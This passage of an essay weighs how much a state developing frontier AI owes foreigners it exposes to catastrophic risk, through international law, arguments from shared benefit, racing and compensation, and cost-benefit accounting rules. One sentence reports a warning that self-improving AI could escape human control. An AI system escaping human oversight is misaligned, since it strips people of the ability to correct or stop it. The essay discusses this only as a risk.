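Even a clear duty may be hard to enforce. The climate opinion is not directly enforceable, as the law firm Hausfeld notes in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*. A binding judgment requires the consent of the state concerned, and neither the United States nor China has given the International Court of Justice general consent to hear cases against it. If the Court ruled against one of them, the winning state could ask the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, but both countries have a veto there.

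The International Court of Justice held in its climate opinion that every state has a legal interest in the protection of the climate. Even a state that has suffered no damage may therefore demand that another stop its breach, though it may not claim compensation for itself. If the same reasoning applied to AI, Bolivia could object before a disaster occurred and without proving that it was in special danger.

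Compensation is harder to obtain because the injured state must show a sufficiently direct and certain connection between the breach and its losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) describes other obstacles that individuals face when they sue the company. If a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's model and the chatbot gives patients false advice, the local firm may be liable under local law, but whether the American developer is also liable remains unsettled.

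Tran looks for better models in areas such as nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, where governments have used strict liability and shared compensation funds. A fund could pay foreign victims without making them sue in the developer's country. But Tran doubts that governments competing over AI will readily agree to one, and does not propose a specific institution. Compensation also cannot help the million people killed in the regulator example. The International Law Commission similarly prefers prevention because compensation often cannot restore what people had before an accident.

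### How much care is reasonable

The law forbids a source state to ignore foreigners, but it doesn't say how much weight, w, to give them. Under the International Law Commission's articles, the states concerned must seek "an equitable balance of interests". They should consider how great the danger is, how far the source state can reduce it, what precautions would cost and how valuable the activity is to the source state. The Commission assigns no "priority or weight" to these factors.

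If the states cannot agree, the source state may go ahead, but it must still take the others' interests into account. A government that sets w at 0 breaks this rule because it never considers foreigners' interests for their own sake. Setting w at 0.1 does take those interests into account, and the articles do not rule out a value that low.

The articles come closest to equal treatment in their rule on non-discrimination. A state that lets its own residents go to court over a dangerous activity must give people abroad the same access, whatever their nationality. A Bolivian can therefore make the same complaint as an American, but the rule doesn't specify how much her life should count when the government sets a safety standard. The older rules on rivers and fumes that Goodin cites also restrict what a state may do to foreigners without putting a value on their lives.

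Under the articles, the costs of prevention fall first on the company or the source state. Other states may contribute, and those that do can reasonably expect more protection. But if they refuse, the source state must still take the precautions it already owes them.

A tribunal would judge a government's precautions objectively, whatever its motives. A government that cared little for foreigners could comply by taking good precautions for selfish reasons, and incompetence could put a government in breach even if it valued foreigners equally. In the regulator example, the safeguards cost about $60 per citizen and halve a 2 percent chance of a million deaths, so a government that refused them would have difficulty calling its conduct reasonable. It would have a better case for refusing to give up the technology altogether, because the Commission says precautions should not cost so much that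 the activity is no longer economically viable.

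## Justifications a state can offer to the foreigners it endangers

A state that exposes foreigners to a lethal risk may be able to justify that risk to them. Warren Quinn holds that very good reasons can override even the duty not to harm. But they have to count as reasons for the people in danger. The wealth a technology will bring Americans explains why Americans want to take the risk, but it doesn't justify the risk to a Bolivian who is exposed to it.

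Governments and AI developers mostly argue that everyone will gain from the technology, or that a rival would build it anyway. A state could also plead self-defence or necessity, or promise to compensate the victims.

### Shared benefit

The argument from shared benefit runs as follows:

1. Frontier AI will bring cures and growth to people in every country.
2. For each foreigner, these gains are worth more than the added risk of death.
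3. A state may expose someone to a risk that is a good bargain for her.

Developers make large promises in support of step 1. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner 2026) quotes the prospectus that Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public, in which the company says it believes AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and the major infectious diseases. Governments differ in how much they promise foreigners. In July 2025, the American government looked forward in its AI action plan to a golden age "for the American people", while China's premier, Li Qiang, said China would share its AI products with other countries, especially poorer ones.

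The most detailed case for step 2 is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026). He argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is more like risky surgery for a fatal heart condition than like Russian roulette, because 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

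Bostrom also asks how long to wait for safety research. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, then in his basic model people alive today would do best to wait about nine years before launching. The chance that everyone dies would then be 19 percent. After that, ordinary deaths during another year's wait would take away more expected years of life than the extra safety would add. His more elaborate models often favour moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it, because researchers can learn most from studying the actual system.

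These figures are averages for the world's population. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but leaves that question aside, and a foreigner would want it answered. Suppose a failure would kill everyone, but a Bolivian farmer with 40 years left might not get the treatments if AI goes well. The largest risk worth taking, for the sake of her own life expectancy, would be:

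| Her chance of getting the treatments | If they give her 1,400 years | If they give her 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 97% | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% | 5% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

If the treatments are as good as Bostrom supposes, even a slim chance of getting them would justify exposing a foreigner to an enormous risk. If they are more modest, the justification depends almost entirely on whether she would get them. Bostrom thinks poor and sick people should generally want an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait, but this assumes that they would share in the benefits.

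A state that justifies endangering foreigners by the benefits they will share can later withhold those benefits. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, though the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. A state that relies on this justification should therefore bind itself to share before it takes the risk, because afterwards it might no longer need anything from the countries it endangered.

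Bostrom considers only people who already exist and warns that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. Häggström reads him as mostly favouring speed and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Whether a good bargain can replace consent

The comparison with surgery gives little support to step 3. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, even if the operation would greatly raise her life expectancy. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without asking, but only because they can't ask her. Bolivians can answer, and they have a government that can speak for them.

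A person may also reject an option that would raise her life expectancy. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, and that many might refuse even with $10,000 added. Young, healthy people should want a later launch than people who are old or ill. So a launch date that is best on average will be a bad choice for some of the people it endangers.

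A state can fairly argue that no individual can have a veto over a risk that everyone shares. Cities chlorinate drinking water without asking each resident, but residents can vote out the council responsible. The example therefore supports replacing individual consent with a fair collective decision, but not skipping that decision because officials are sure of the answer. If the bargain is as good as the state believes, the state should be able to persuade at least some foreign governments to accept it.

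Shared benefit may also justify a technology without justifying a refusal to make it safer. In the regulator example, the safeguards cut the risk of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the cures would arrive just as soon with the safeguards, foreigners gain nothing from the extra percentage point of risk. The state would have to show that the safeguards would delay the cures by enough to matter.

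### A rival would do it anyway

Suppose two states are developing a dangerous technology. If both go ahead, the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent. If only one does, the chance is still 4 percent, so each can say it adds only one percentage point.

If the catastrophe would kill 950,000 foreigners, the percentage point of risk that the state adds amounts to 9,500 expected foreign deaths. If it would kill everyone alive, that point amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The four points added by the rival reduce neither these numbers nor the state's responsibility for them, just as a man who poisons one villager is no less guilty because a plague has just killed four others.

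Because of the rival, abstaining would remove one point of risk instead of five, so a state need not give up as much to abstain.

Sometimes replacement would be complete, and the risk would be 5 percent whatever the state did. A hired killer still can't excuse himself by saying that his client had a second killer waiting. But Bernard Williams described a harder case. George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job developing chemical weapons. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue it more eagerly. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse. Many people would also forgive him for accepting if he actually slowed the work.

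A state's argument that it adds little to the existing risk is much weaker when every state uses it. Suppose two states together create five points of risk, and there would be none if both abstained. If each admits only to the one point it adds to the risk the other already creates, neither takes responsibility for the remaining three.

Whether the states could agree to stop depends on how much they want the technology. If each would accept two percentage points of added risk to have it, each will go ahead when its rival does, since that adds only one point, but will abstain when its rival abstains, since going ahead alone would add four. Such a state has strong reason to seek an agreement, and little reason to break one if it can check that the rival is complying. A state that would accept six points would go ahead even if its rival stopped, so it would be making an excuse if it gave the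 rival as its reason.

A government can also cite fewer rivals to justify the risk than a company can. Anthropic can say that OpenAI would take its place if it stopped, but the American government can regulate both companies, so it can cite only developers abroad.

### The dispute over Anthropic

Anthropic has argued that the risk might go up if a careful developer stopped. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had previously committed to pausing if it could not make its next models safe enough. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, citing a collective action problem in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if others paused (Anthropic 2026). If so, abstaining in the example above would raise the risk from 5 percent to, say, 6 percent, and going ahead would protect foreigners.

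This is true only if Anthropic is safer than the developers that would replace it and does not make them hurry. Developers seem to differ in safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, though Mistral complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the grading penalises open models.

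The claim that Anthropic doesn't make its competitors hurry has less support. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, was resigning because he thought the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. If he is right, each company is rushing partly because of the other. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers continue, "has not yet arisen".

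Anthropic's October prospectus made the dispute more public. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that models may improve faster than it can make them safe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that the company's core plan is to have AI help build better AI, which the company says it needs to do to keep up with its rivals.

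The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, the day before the shares began trading. The share sale raised more than $81 billion. The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors while quietly weakening its safety pledges. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. They include Jeff McMahan, whose views on partiality and enabling harm appear above, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible.

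Anthropic's warnings mean it can't plead ignorance if something goes wrong, but they don't refute its argument, because someone can sincerely fear a technology and still think it will be safer in their own hands than in a competitor's. The statement doesn't cover what would happen if Anthropic stopped, and its signatories would probably disagree about that.

They have a better case against letting Anthropic judge the matter for itself. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned that a company can persuade itself that it serves everyone by dominating (reported in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Anthropic also profits greatly from the belief that the world is safer with it in the lead. Governments have a similar interest in believing that their own country should win.

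The prospectus is also a poor way to justify the risk to everyone who bears it, because its warnings are addressed to investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages to risks. An investor who reads them can decide not to buy the shares, but a Bolivian can't decline the risk to her life.

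### Self-defence and necessity

In a May 2025 interview, Vice President JD Vance wondered whether Americans would end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI if the United States paused and China did not. This is partly an argument that China would develop the technology anyway, but it also suggests that Americans would be defending themselves by continuing.

Self-defence can justify harming an attacker. Bolivians are not attacking anyone, so the state has to justify endangering bystanders, as if it were returning fire through a crowd. People usually accept this only under strict conditions:

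1. The threat is grave and imminent.
2. No less harmful way of averting it is available.
3. The harm averted is much greater than the harm to bystanders.

Under international law, a state can't plead necessity if it helped create the emergency. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that environmental dangers had forced it to abandon a joint dam project on the Danube. The court found that the dangers were uncertain and not imminent, that Hungary had other ways to respond, and that it had helped cause the situation.

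A state could meet these conditions if a hostile government were about to finish an AI system for conquering or killing people everywhere, and only a rival system could stop it. Bolivians might then accept some added risk, because the state would be protecting them too.

The present AI race is much further from meeting these conditions. If joining it adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction, joining must avert something much worse than 80 million expected deaths to be justified. Chinese domination would be a terrible loss of freedom for Americans, but a Bolivian might care less about which of two foreign powers had the most advanced AI. The state can't answer her by giving her life a low weight w, because that would explain its decision to its own citizens without justifying it to her.

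States also have alternatives to racing. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were neck and neck, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. He also warns that a pause could fail if countries cheated, work moved into secret military programmes, or accusations of cheating started a conflict. These are serious worries, but a state that has not tried to negotiate can hardly say that it had no choice but to race.

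A state can't easily use the race to justify refusing cheap safeguards either. The $20 billion in the regulator example is about a quarter of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. Delay might matter more than money, so the state would have to show that the safeguards would slow it down enough to lose the race.

The two leading countries are also creating much of the emergency, since each hurries because the other does. Either might still be allowed to defend itself if the danger became acute. A man who carelessly starts a fire may still break down a neighbour's fence to put it out, but he has a weaker excuse for the damage than a passer-by would have, and a stronger duty to pay for it.

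### Compensation

The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker acts permissibly but owes the owner for the damage. A state might similarly argue that it may endanger foreigners as long as it pays for any harm.

Compensation works for the hiker because the owner survives, money can replace the furniture, and the hiker is still there to pay. After a disaster that killed 950,000 foreigners, the state could compensate only their families. At $10 million per death, it would owe $9.5 trillion, nearly a third of annual American economic output. It might pay this over several decades, if it survived and kept its word.

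A promise to compensate foreigners is worth least in the worst disaster, because if everyone dies, nobody is left to pay or be paid. It also gives a developer no extra reason to prevent extinction, since a company would face enormous claims for killing a tenth of humanity but none for killing everyone.

A state could avoid this problem by paying people in advance for the risk. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000. Paying that to each of the roughly 7.7 billion people outside the United States would cost about $770 trillion, several times the world's annual output. Many poor people would accept less, but a state that paid only what they would accept could endanger people in the poorest countries for the least money.

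A state could make its promise of shared benefit more credible by giving foreigners shares in AI companies, or an enforceable right to any medicines that AI helps to discover. But unless they or their governments could refuse the offer, the state would be forcing them to give up safety in exchange for compensation that it alone had chosen.

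## Domestic-only and global accounting in regulatory analysis

International law leaves governments a good deal of freedom to decide how much weight to give foreigners when setting safety standards. Officials often make this decision through the rules for cost-benefit analysis, which determine whose costs and benefits an agency counts. Domestic-only accounting includes only those of the country's own citizens and residents, while global accounting includes those of people in all countries.

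### How a regulator prices a life-saving rule

An agency estimates how many deaths a rule would prevent, multiplies that number by the value of a statistical life (VSL) and compares the result with the rule's cost. The VSL comes from how people trade money against small risks of death. Suppose 100,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death for $100 more in pay. On average, one of them will die from the extra risk, and together they receive $10 million, so their VSL is $10 million, although none of them has agreed to die for that sum.

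In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025), Viscusi recommends that agencies take the value of a statistical life from studies that match wages with the US government's census of fatal injuries at work. He warns that estimates based on older data may be 70 to 80 percent too high because of publication bias.

For a hazard that crosses borders, the choice of whose deaths to count can matter far more than such errors. In the regulator example, the safeguards cost $20 billion and would prevent 10,000 deaths, so they pass a cost-benefit test at any VSL above $2 million if the agency counts every death. If it counts only the 500 citizens, the VSL must exceed $40 million, far more than American agencies use.

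### Circular A-4

American agencies follow Circular A-4, a guide to regulatory analysis from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major regulations. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, quotes the 2003 version, under which agencies should focus on effects on "citizens and residents of the United States" and report effects beyond the country's borders separately. Residence matters as well as citizenship, so a Bolivian who lives in Chicago counts fully, unlike one who lives in La Paz.

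Under these rules, the main analysis of the safeguards would show a net loss of $15 billion, as if w were 0. A separate table could show the 9,500 foreign deaths, and an official who read it might still approve the safeguards. In practice, agencies seldom did this. Dana notes that a Carter-era executive order seemed to require agencies to consider effects abroad, but that they largely ignored it.

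The Biden administration issued a new version of Circular A-4 in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) explains that the new version told agencies to consider all relevant effects of a rule, including in some cases those on non-citizens living abroad. An agency that made global effects its main analysis was supposed to add a supplementary analysis of effects on US citizens and residents, unless it could not reasonably separate those from the global effects. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025.

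On 12 February 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the 2023 revision of Circular A-4 and reinstated the 2003 version. The White House's list of memoranda shows no replacement in the first half of 2026, and the 2003 version remains the default in December 2026. An agency writing a safety rule for frontier AI today would therefore leave foreign deaths out of its main analysis, unless the statute behind the rule required otherwise.

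### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. An agency multiplies it by the number of tons a rule would prevent. Carbon dioxide spreads through the atmosphere, so a ton from Ohio harms Bolivians as much as a ton from Bolivia does. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the agency counts harm to foreigners.

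Climate change harms other countries much more than it harms the United States. Dana cites a 2000 study by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who estimated that warming would cost the world 1.88 percent of its output but the United States only 0.45 percent. They estimated that worse health would cost Africa 3 percent of its output and the United States 0.02 percent.

Successive administrations have used very different figures, which the journalist Lisa Friedman reports:

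| Administration | Whose losses it counted | Social cost of a ton |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | Everyone's | $42 |
| Trump, first term | Americans' | Less than $5 |
| Biden | Everyone's | $190 |
| Trump, second term | No standard estimate | None |

Most of the fall under Trump came from leaving out foreigners. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2020 that the domestic estimates were about seven times lower than the global ones. The rise under Biden had other causes. His administration first restored the Obama figure, which was $51 after inflation, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later raised it to $190 by using newer research on climate damage and a lower discount rate. Comparing $5 with $190 therefore greatly exaggerates how much foreign lives and property add to the figure.

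The second Trump administration has gone further than domestic-only accounting. In May 2025, Clark, then acting head of OMB's regulatory office, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), which told agencies to consider only the domestic effects of greenhouse gases unless the law requires more. It also told them not to put a dollar value on those effects, even where a court ruling requires them to measure the emissions. Clark argued that the uncertainties were too great and that such figures would mislead the public.

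This policy disregards harm to Americans as well as to foreigners. Even a social cost of carbon of $5 a ton gives some weight to a death from heat in Phoenix. If an agency assigns a dollar value to a company's costs but not to that death, officials can easily give the death no weight.

The EPA has since abandoned much of its climate regulation. In February 2026 it withdrew its 2009 endangerment finding and the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles that rested on it, according to its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). Eight months later it analysed a proposal to change its rules for oil and gas wells. That analysis, *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), gives the economic gains in dollars in one table and the expected increase in emissions in another. It is uncertain whether courts will accept a complete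 retreat, according to Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*.

### What courts have decided

American courts have let agencies count harm to foreigners, but they have not established a general duty to do so.

In 2007 a federal appeals court reviewed fuel economy standards for light trucks. The agency responsible had given no value to lower carbon emissions because estimates varied so much. The court replied that the value was uncertain but certainly not zero. That reasoning also counts against Clark's argument from uncertainty.

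Manufacturers of commercial refrigerators challenged the global figure in *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy*, arguing that the department had weighed global benefits against only domestic costs. In 2016 another appeals court ruled for the department, reasoning that saving energy at home has global effects and that an agency may consider them.

In 2020 a federal court in California struck down the Interior Department's repeal of limits on wasted methane, partly because the department had counted only domestic damage without adequately justifying it. In 2022 a federal judge in Louisiana barred the Biden administration from using its estimates of global climate damage. An appeals court suspended his order within weeks and dismissed the case in 2023 because the states that sued had not shown that the estimates themselves injured them.

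Clark points out that the Supreme Court has never required agencies to put a price on greenhouse gas emissions. If an appeals court does require it, he wants the agency to ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to apply a court's reasoning to other cases.

### The British approach

Britain's equivalent of Circular A-4 is the Treasury's Green Book. Its 2003 edition had a similar rule, under which officials were to report significant effects on people and firms outside the United Kingdom separately. The edition also said that a proposal should generally not go ahead if it imposed a net cost on the United Kingdom, even if the world as a whole would gain. Read strictly, that would rule out the safeguards in the regulator example, however many foreigners they saved.

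In 2002 the British government recommended a carbon value based on damage to the whole world. Since 2009 it has based its carbon values on the cost of meeting its emissions targets, and in 2021 it set the central value for a ton emitted in 2020 at £241. Under this method an analyst doesn't have to decide whose losses count, because Parliament and ministers have already chosen a target. The value may be high because cutting emissions is expensive, so it doesn't show that Britain gave foreigners more weight than the Biden administration did.

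### The case for domestic-only accounting

Viscusi reviewed the draft 2023 circular for OMB and objected to letting global benefits replace domestic ones in the main analysis. He argues that statutes often direct agencies to benefit the "Nation", and that the purpose of American policy is to reflect what American citizens want rather than to maximise the world's welfare. He adds that nobody can tell whether a rule treats rich and poor Americans fairly without knowing its domestic effects.

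The argument from statutes has some force. Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count* (2014) observes that the Clean Air Act mainly aims to protect the nation's air for its own population. But it also notes a reciprocity provision, which allows the EPA to have states reduce pollution that endangers a foreign country if that country gives the United States similar protection.

A statute's purpose doesn't settle how an agency should treat side effects. If Congress tells an agency to build dams for the nation's benefit, it hasn't told the agency to ignore a village across the border that a dam would flood. Congress could explicitly order agencies to ignore foreigners, and they would have to obey, but Congress would still need to justify the order.

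Defenders of domestic-only accounting also appeal to accountability. Citizens bear the cost of a rule and can vote out the government responsible, so they should be able to see how the rule benefits them. This is a good reason to publish the domestic figures, which the 2023 circular normally required anyway, but a weaker reason to leave foreigners out. Most of the cost of a safety rule falls on companies and their customers, and companies have no claim to money they save by wronging foreigners.

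Domestic-only accounting also requires an agency to leave out costs that fall on foreigners. If foreign shareholders would bear a quarter of the $20 billion, the safeguards cost Americans $15 billion. They would still fail, because their benefit to Americans is only $5 billion. But an agency that counts everyone's costs and only American lives is applying neither method consistently.

### The case for global accounting

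Someone who thinks all lives matter equally will favour global accounting on moral grounds, but it may also serve American interests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, damage abroad can affect the welfare of people in the United States, and American cuts in emissions may lead other countries to make cuts that benefit Americans. Sceptics reply that other countries may not fully reciprocate.

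The argument from reciprocity depends on how many countries respond. Suppose each ton of carbon does $10 of damage in each of ten similar countries, and preventing a ton costs $50. A country that counts only its own losses won't act, since it would pay $50 to save itself $10. If all ten each prevent a ton, each pays $50 and avoids $100 of damage.

If one country goes first and four others follow, the first country avoids $50 of damage and breaks even. With fewer than four followers, it loses money. A selfish government should therefore count benefits to foreigners only to the extent that doing so changes what other governments do. Reciprocity gives such a government little reason to protect Bolivians, because Bolivia has no frontier developers to regulate in return, and the government's other reasons to protect foreigners also give Bolivians little protection.

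Viscusi accepts much of this. He supports reporting global benefits for climate policies, and he would count both the value of reciprocity to Americans and any concern they have for people abroad. Counting that concern brings him close to a third method, which gives foreign lives whatever value citizens place on them.

### What citizens would pay to protect foreigners

Dana, like Rowell and Wexler, proposes that an agency value foreign lives at what people at home would pay to protect them. Dana argues that economists already count people's preferences without judging them. If an American will pay for fancy sneakers or an enormous car, losing these things counts as a cost to her, even if she would be better off not wanting them. Her willingness to pay to save people in Bangladesh should count for the same reason.

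Some economists resist counting altruism because doing so can count the same benefit twice. Suppose a Bolivian would pay $50 to avoid a risk and an American would pay $10 to spare him from it. If the American cares about the Bolivian's welfare as the Bolivian sees it, adding the two sums may count that welfare twice. Dana replies that this can't happen in a domestic analysis, which excludes the Bolivian's $50.

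Dana also answers Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who suggested that Americans value foreign lives so little that the amount isn't worth measuring. One estimate, based on foreign aid, is that American taxpayers value a foreign life at an eighth of an American one. Since climate change will kill more than eight foreigners for every American, the foreign deaths would count for more in total than the American ones even at this low weight.

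In the regulator example, a w of one-eighth adds about $11.9 billion for foreigners to the $5 billion for citizens. The foreign deaths again count for more in total than the domestic ones, but the combined $16.9 billion is still less than the safeguards cost.

Foreign aid may be a poor measure of what Americans would pay. Dana notes that private gifts and money sent to people in developing countries came to $95.2 billion in 2005. He thinks even this understates Americans' concern, because people may give less if they expect others to give, fear corrupt officials will steal the money, or don't know about the danger. He therefore prefers surveys. Respondents may exaggerate their generosity, but if they do so equally for Americans and foreigners, the ratio between the two answers can still be accurate. In his own surveys, he found much smaller differences than the aid figures imply.

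Cordes would start from the same principle but report a range. An agency would present the full global benefits as an upper bound, then reduce them to reflect what Americans would pay. It would list both figures separately from the domestic benefits. A range would be more honest than a single uncertain number. For the safeguards, though, it could extend from just above $5 billion to $100 billion, so someone would still have to choose a weight before deciding whether to require them.

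Dana concedes that it would be troubling if Americans turned out to value white European lives much more than black African ones. He answers that the existing method is hardly better, since it values both at zero. That is a fair defence of his proposal against domestic-only accounting, but not against global accounting, which can avoid both problems.

Willingness to pay also treats safety as something Americans buy for foreigners, which suits foreign aid. But if foreigners have a right not to be endangered, the relevant sum is what they would accept to bear the risk. Viscusi opposes this measure because the amounts people say they would accept are often much higher than what they would pay, and are hard to reconcile with rational choice. His objection gives agencies a reason to distrust the higher number, but it doesn't show that a developer is free to impose the risk unless someone pays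 it to stop.

### Masur's objections

Any fixed value for foreign lives may be unworkable. In *The Intractable Normative Complexities of Valuing Foreign Lives*, a 2015 reply to Rowell and Wexler, Masur imagines a fully cosmopolitan United States that wants only to increase human welfare. He thinks the EPA would still not know what value to use for climate policy, because no country can solve the problem alone and the best policy is the one most likely to get other countries to act.

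China and India might sign a treaty sooner if the United States acted as if their citizens' lives were worth nothing, because they would realise that they had to protect their own people. Or they might respond better if the United States showed good faith by valuing their citizens' lives as much as those of its own. The better approach could vary by country and problem.

Masur also doubts that governments should always publish the value they use, because negotiators often gain from keeping their position secret. But he acknowledges that secrecy would be hard to maintain. Governments would readily disclose a high value, so other countries would assume that an undisclosed value was low.

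War complicates the question further, because even a cosmopolitan may distinguish a foreign soldier from a civilian, or a war of defence from a war of aggression. Masur also notes that American agencies use different values of a statistical life even for Americans, without explaining why, which makes agreement on how to value foreign lives seem unlikely.

His argument about treaties shows that a government may have reason to bluff, but not that the value of a foreign life changes with each negotiation. A cosmopolitan agency could keep w at 1, estimate how many deaths each policy would prevent once other countries had responded, and choose the policy that would prevent the most. It might conclude that feigning indifference to foreign deaths would save the most lives, but it would still have counted all lives equally. However, the agency has to publish its reasoning, so a bluff in its analysis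 could mislead its own citizens and courts as well as foreign negotiators.

The objection is also weaker when one country can reduce a danger by itself. The safeguards in the regulator example halve the risk whatever other governments do. Threatening to withhold them might win concessions from a country that had something to offer, but it would use everyone else's lives as leverage.

### Why poor foreigners can still count for less

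Global accounting includes every foreigner but doesn't necessarily count them equally. Viscusi points out that when the EPA estimated the social cost of carbon in 2022, it used the American value of a statistical life (VSL) for deaths in the United States and adjusted that value for income in other countries. The Mercatus Center's *Why Conservatives and Libertarians Should Think Globally About Environmental Policy* explains that if the VSL is what a group of people will pay to prevent a death among them, a global analysis should use what the whole world will pay, which depends largely on income.

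Analysts usually make the adjustment with this formula:

foreign VSL = American VSL × (foreign income ÷ American income)^e

Here e is the income elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. Viscusi cites American estimates as low as 0.25 and as high as 1.4, and says agencies often use 1. For a country with a twentieth of American income per person, the choice makes a large difference:

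| Income elasticity | VSL in the poorer country | Weight relative to an American (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $4.7 million | 0.47 |
| 1 | $500,000 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 | $150,000 | 0.015 |

Average income outside the United States is about an eighth of the American level at market exchange rates. If the elasticity is 1 and the victims are a cross-section of the world's population, the 9,500 foreign deaths would count for an average of $1.25 million each. The safeguards would be worth $16.9 billion, the same as under the weight taken from foreign aid. An agency using global accounting would still reject them.

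Valuing lives differently by country has long been controversial. In the 1990s, economists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change provoked protests when they valued a death in a poor country at a small fraction of a death in a rich one.

There is a good argument for a lower VSL when poor people pay for their own safety. If Bolivians would spend at most $500,000 to prevent one expected death, a government that made them spend $10 million would be taking money they would rather use for food or clinics. But in the regulator example, American companies would pay for the safeguards. Refusing to require them because Bolivians could not have afforded them would leave Bolivians in greater danger without giving them any more money for clinics.

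An agency could correct for income by giving more weight to a dollar that goes to a poor person. The 2023 circular suggested weights that rise by about 1.4 percent for each 1 percent fall in income, though Febrizio and colleagues note that agencies still had to present unweighted estimates. If an agency extended the formula to a country with a twentieth of American income, such as Bolivia, each dollar would count about 66 times as much, and a VSL of $500,000 would become $33 million. A Bolivian's death would then count for more than three American deaths, which few people would accept either. Viscusi and Cordes both oppose using such weights in the main result, because the weights mix judgements about fairness with estimates of efficiency.

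Using one VSL for everyone would be simpler, and agencies generally do this within the United States. Viscusi calculates that the average VSL is 1.9 times what researchers would estimate for a worker at the tenth percentile of income, but he wants agencies to use the average for that worker too because this treats all lives equally. Someone who accepts his reason could still give Bolivians less weight for being foreign, but not for being poor.

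## How much the discount changes the sums for a global catastrophe

In the regulator example, a government that ignores foreigners rejects the safeguards, because they would save only 500 of its own citizens in expectation. If the catastrophe were much larger, the same government might accept them, since preventing the deaths of its own citizens could be enough to justify the cost.

### Counting only American lives

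Shulman and Thornley reach their domestic-only figure of $646 billion in five steps:

1. A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least 5 billion of the world's people, who will number fewer than 9 billion over the next decade. If everyone is equally exposed, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in one.
2. Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
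3. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents about 181,500 deaths in expectation.
4. At $7 million per death, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used in 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
5. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion.

They propose a package of measures that they expect to achieve this cut for less than $400 billion, so it passes when w is 0. They also chose cautious inputs, and their best guess is a cut of 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per death and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

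Of the roughly $320 billion in listed costs, most is for preventing pandemics and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The calculation therefore supports spending to prevent catastrophes in general, but doesn't show what any particular AI rule would achieve.

Foreigners make up about the same share of the victims as in the regulator example, but the result is different because so many more people would die. Counting only American lives, the $20 billion of safeguards would be worth their cost if they lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by just 0.003 percentage points.

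### Adding foreign lives

Shulman and Thornley don't put a figure on the benefit to foreigners. The sums below extend their calculation and are not theirs.

On their assumptions, the same 0.1-point cut would prevent about 4.8 million foreign deaths. At $7 million each, discounted in the same way, these are worth about $17 trillion. The total benefit is then:

$646 billion + w × $17 trillion

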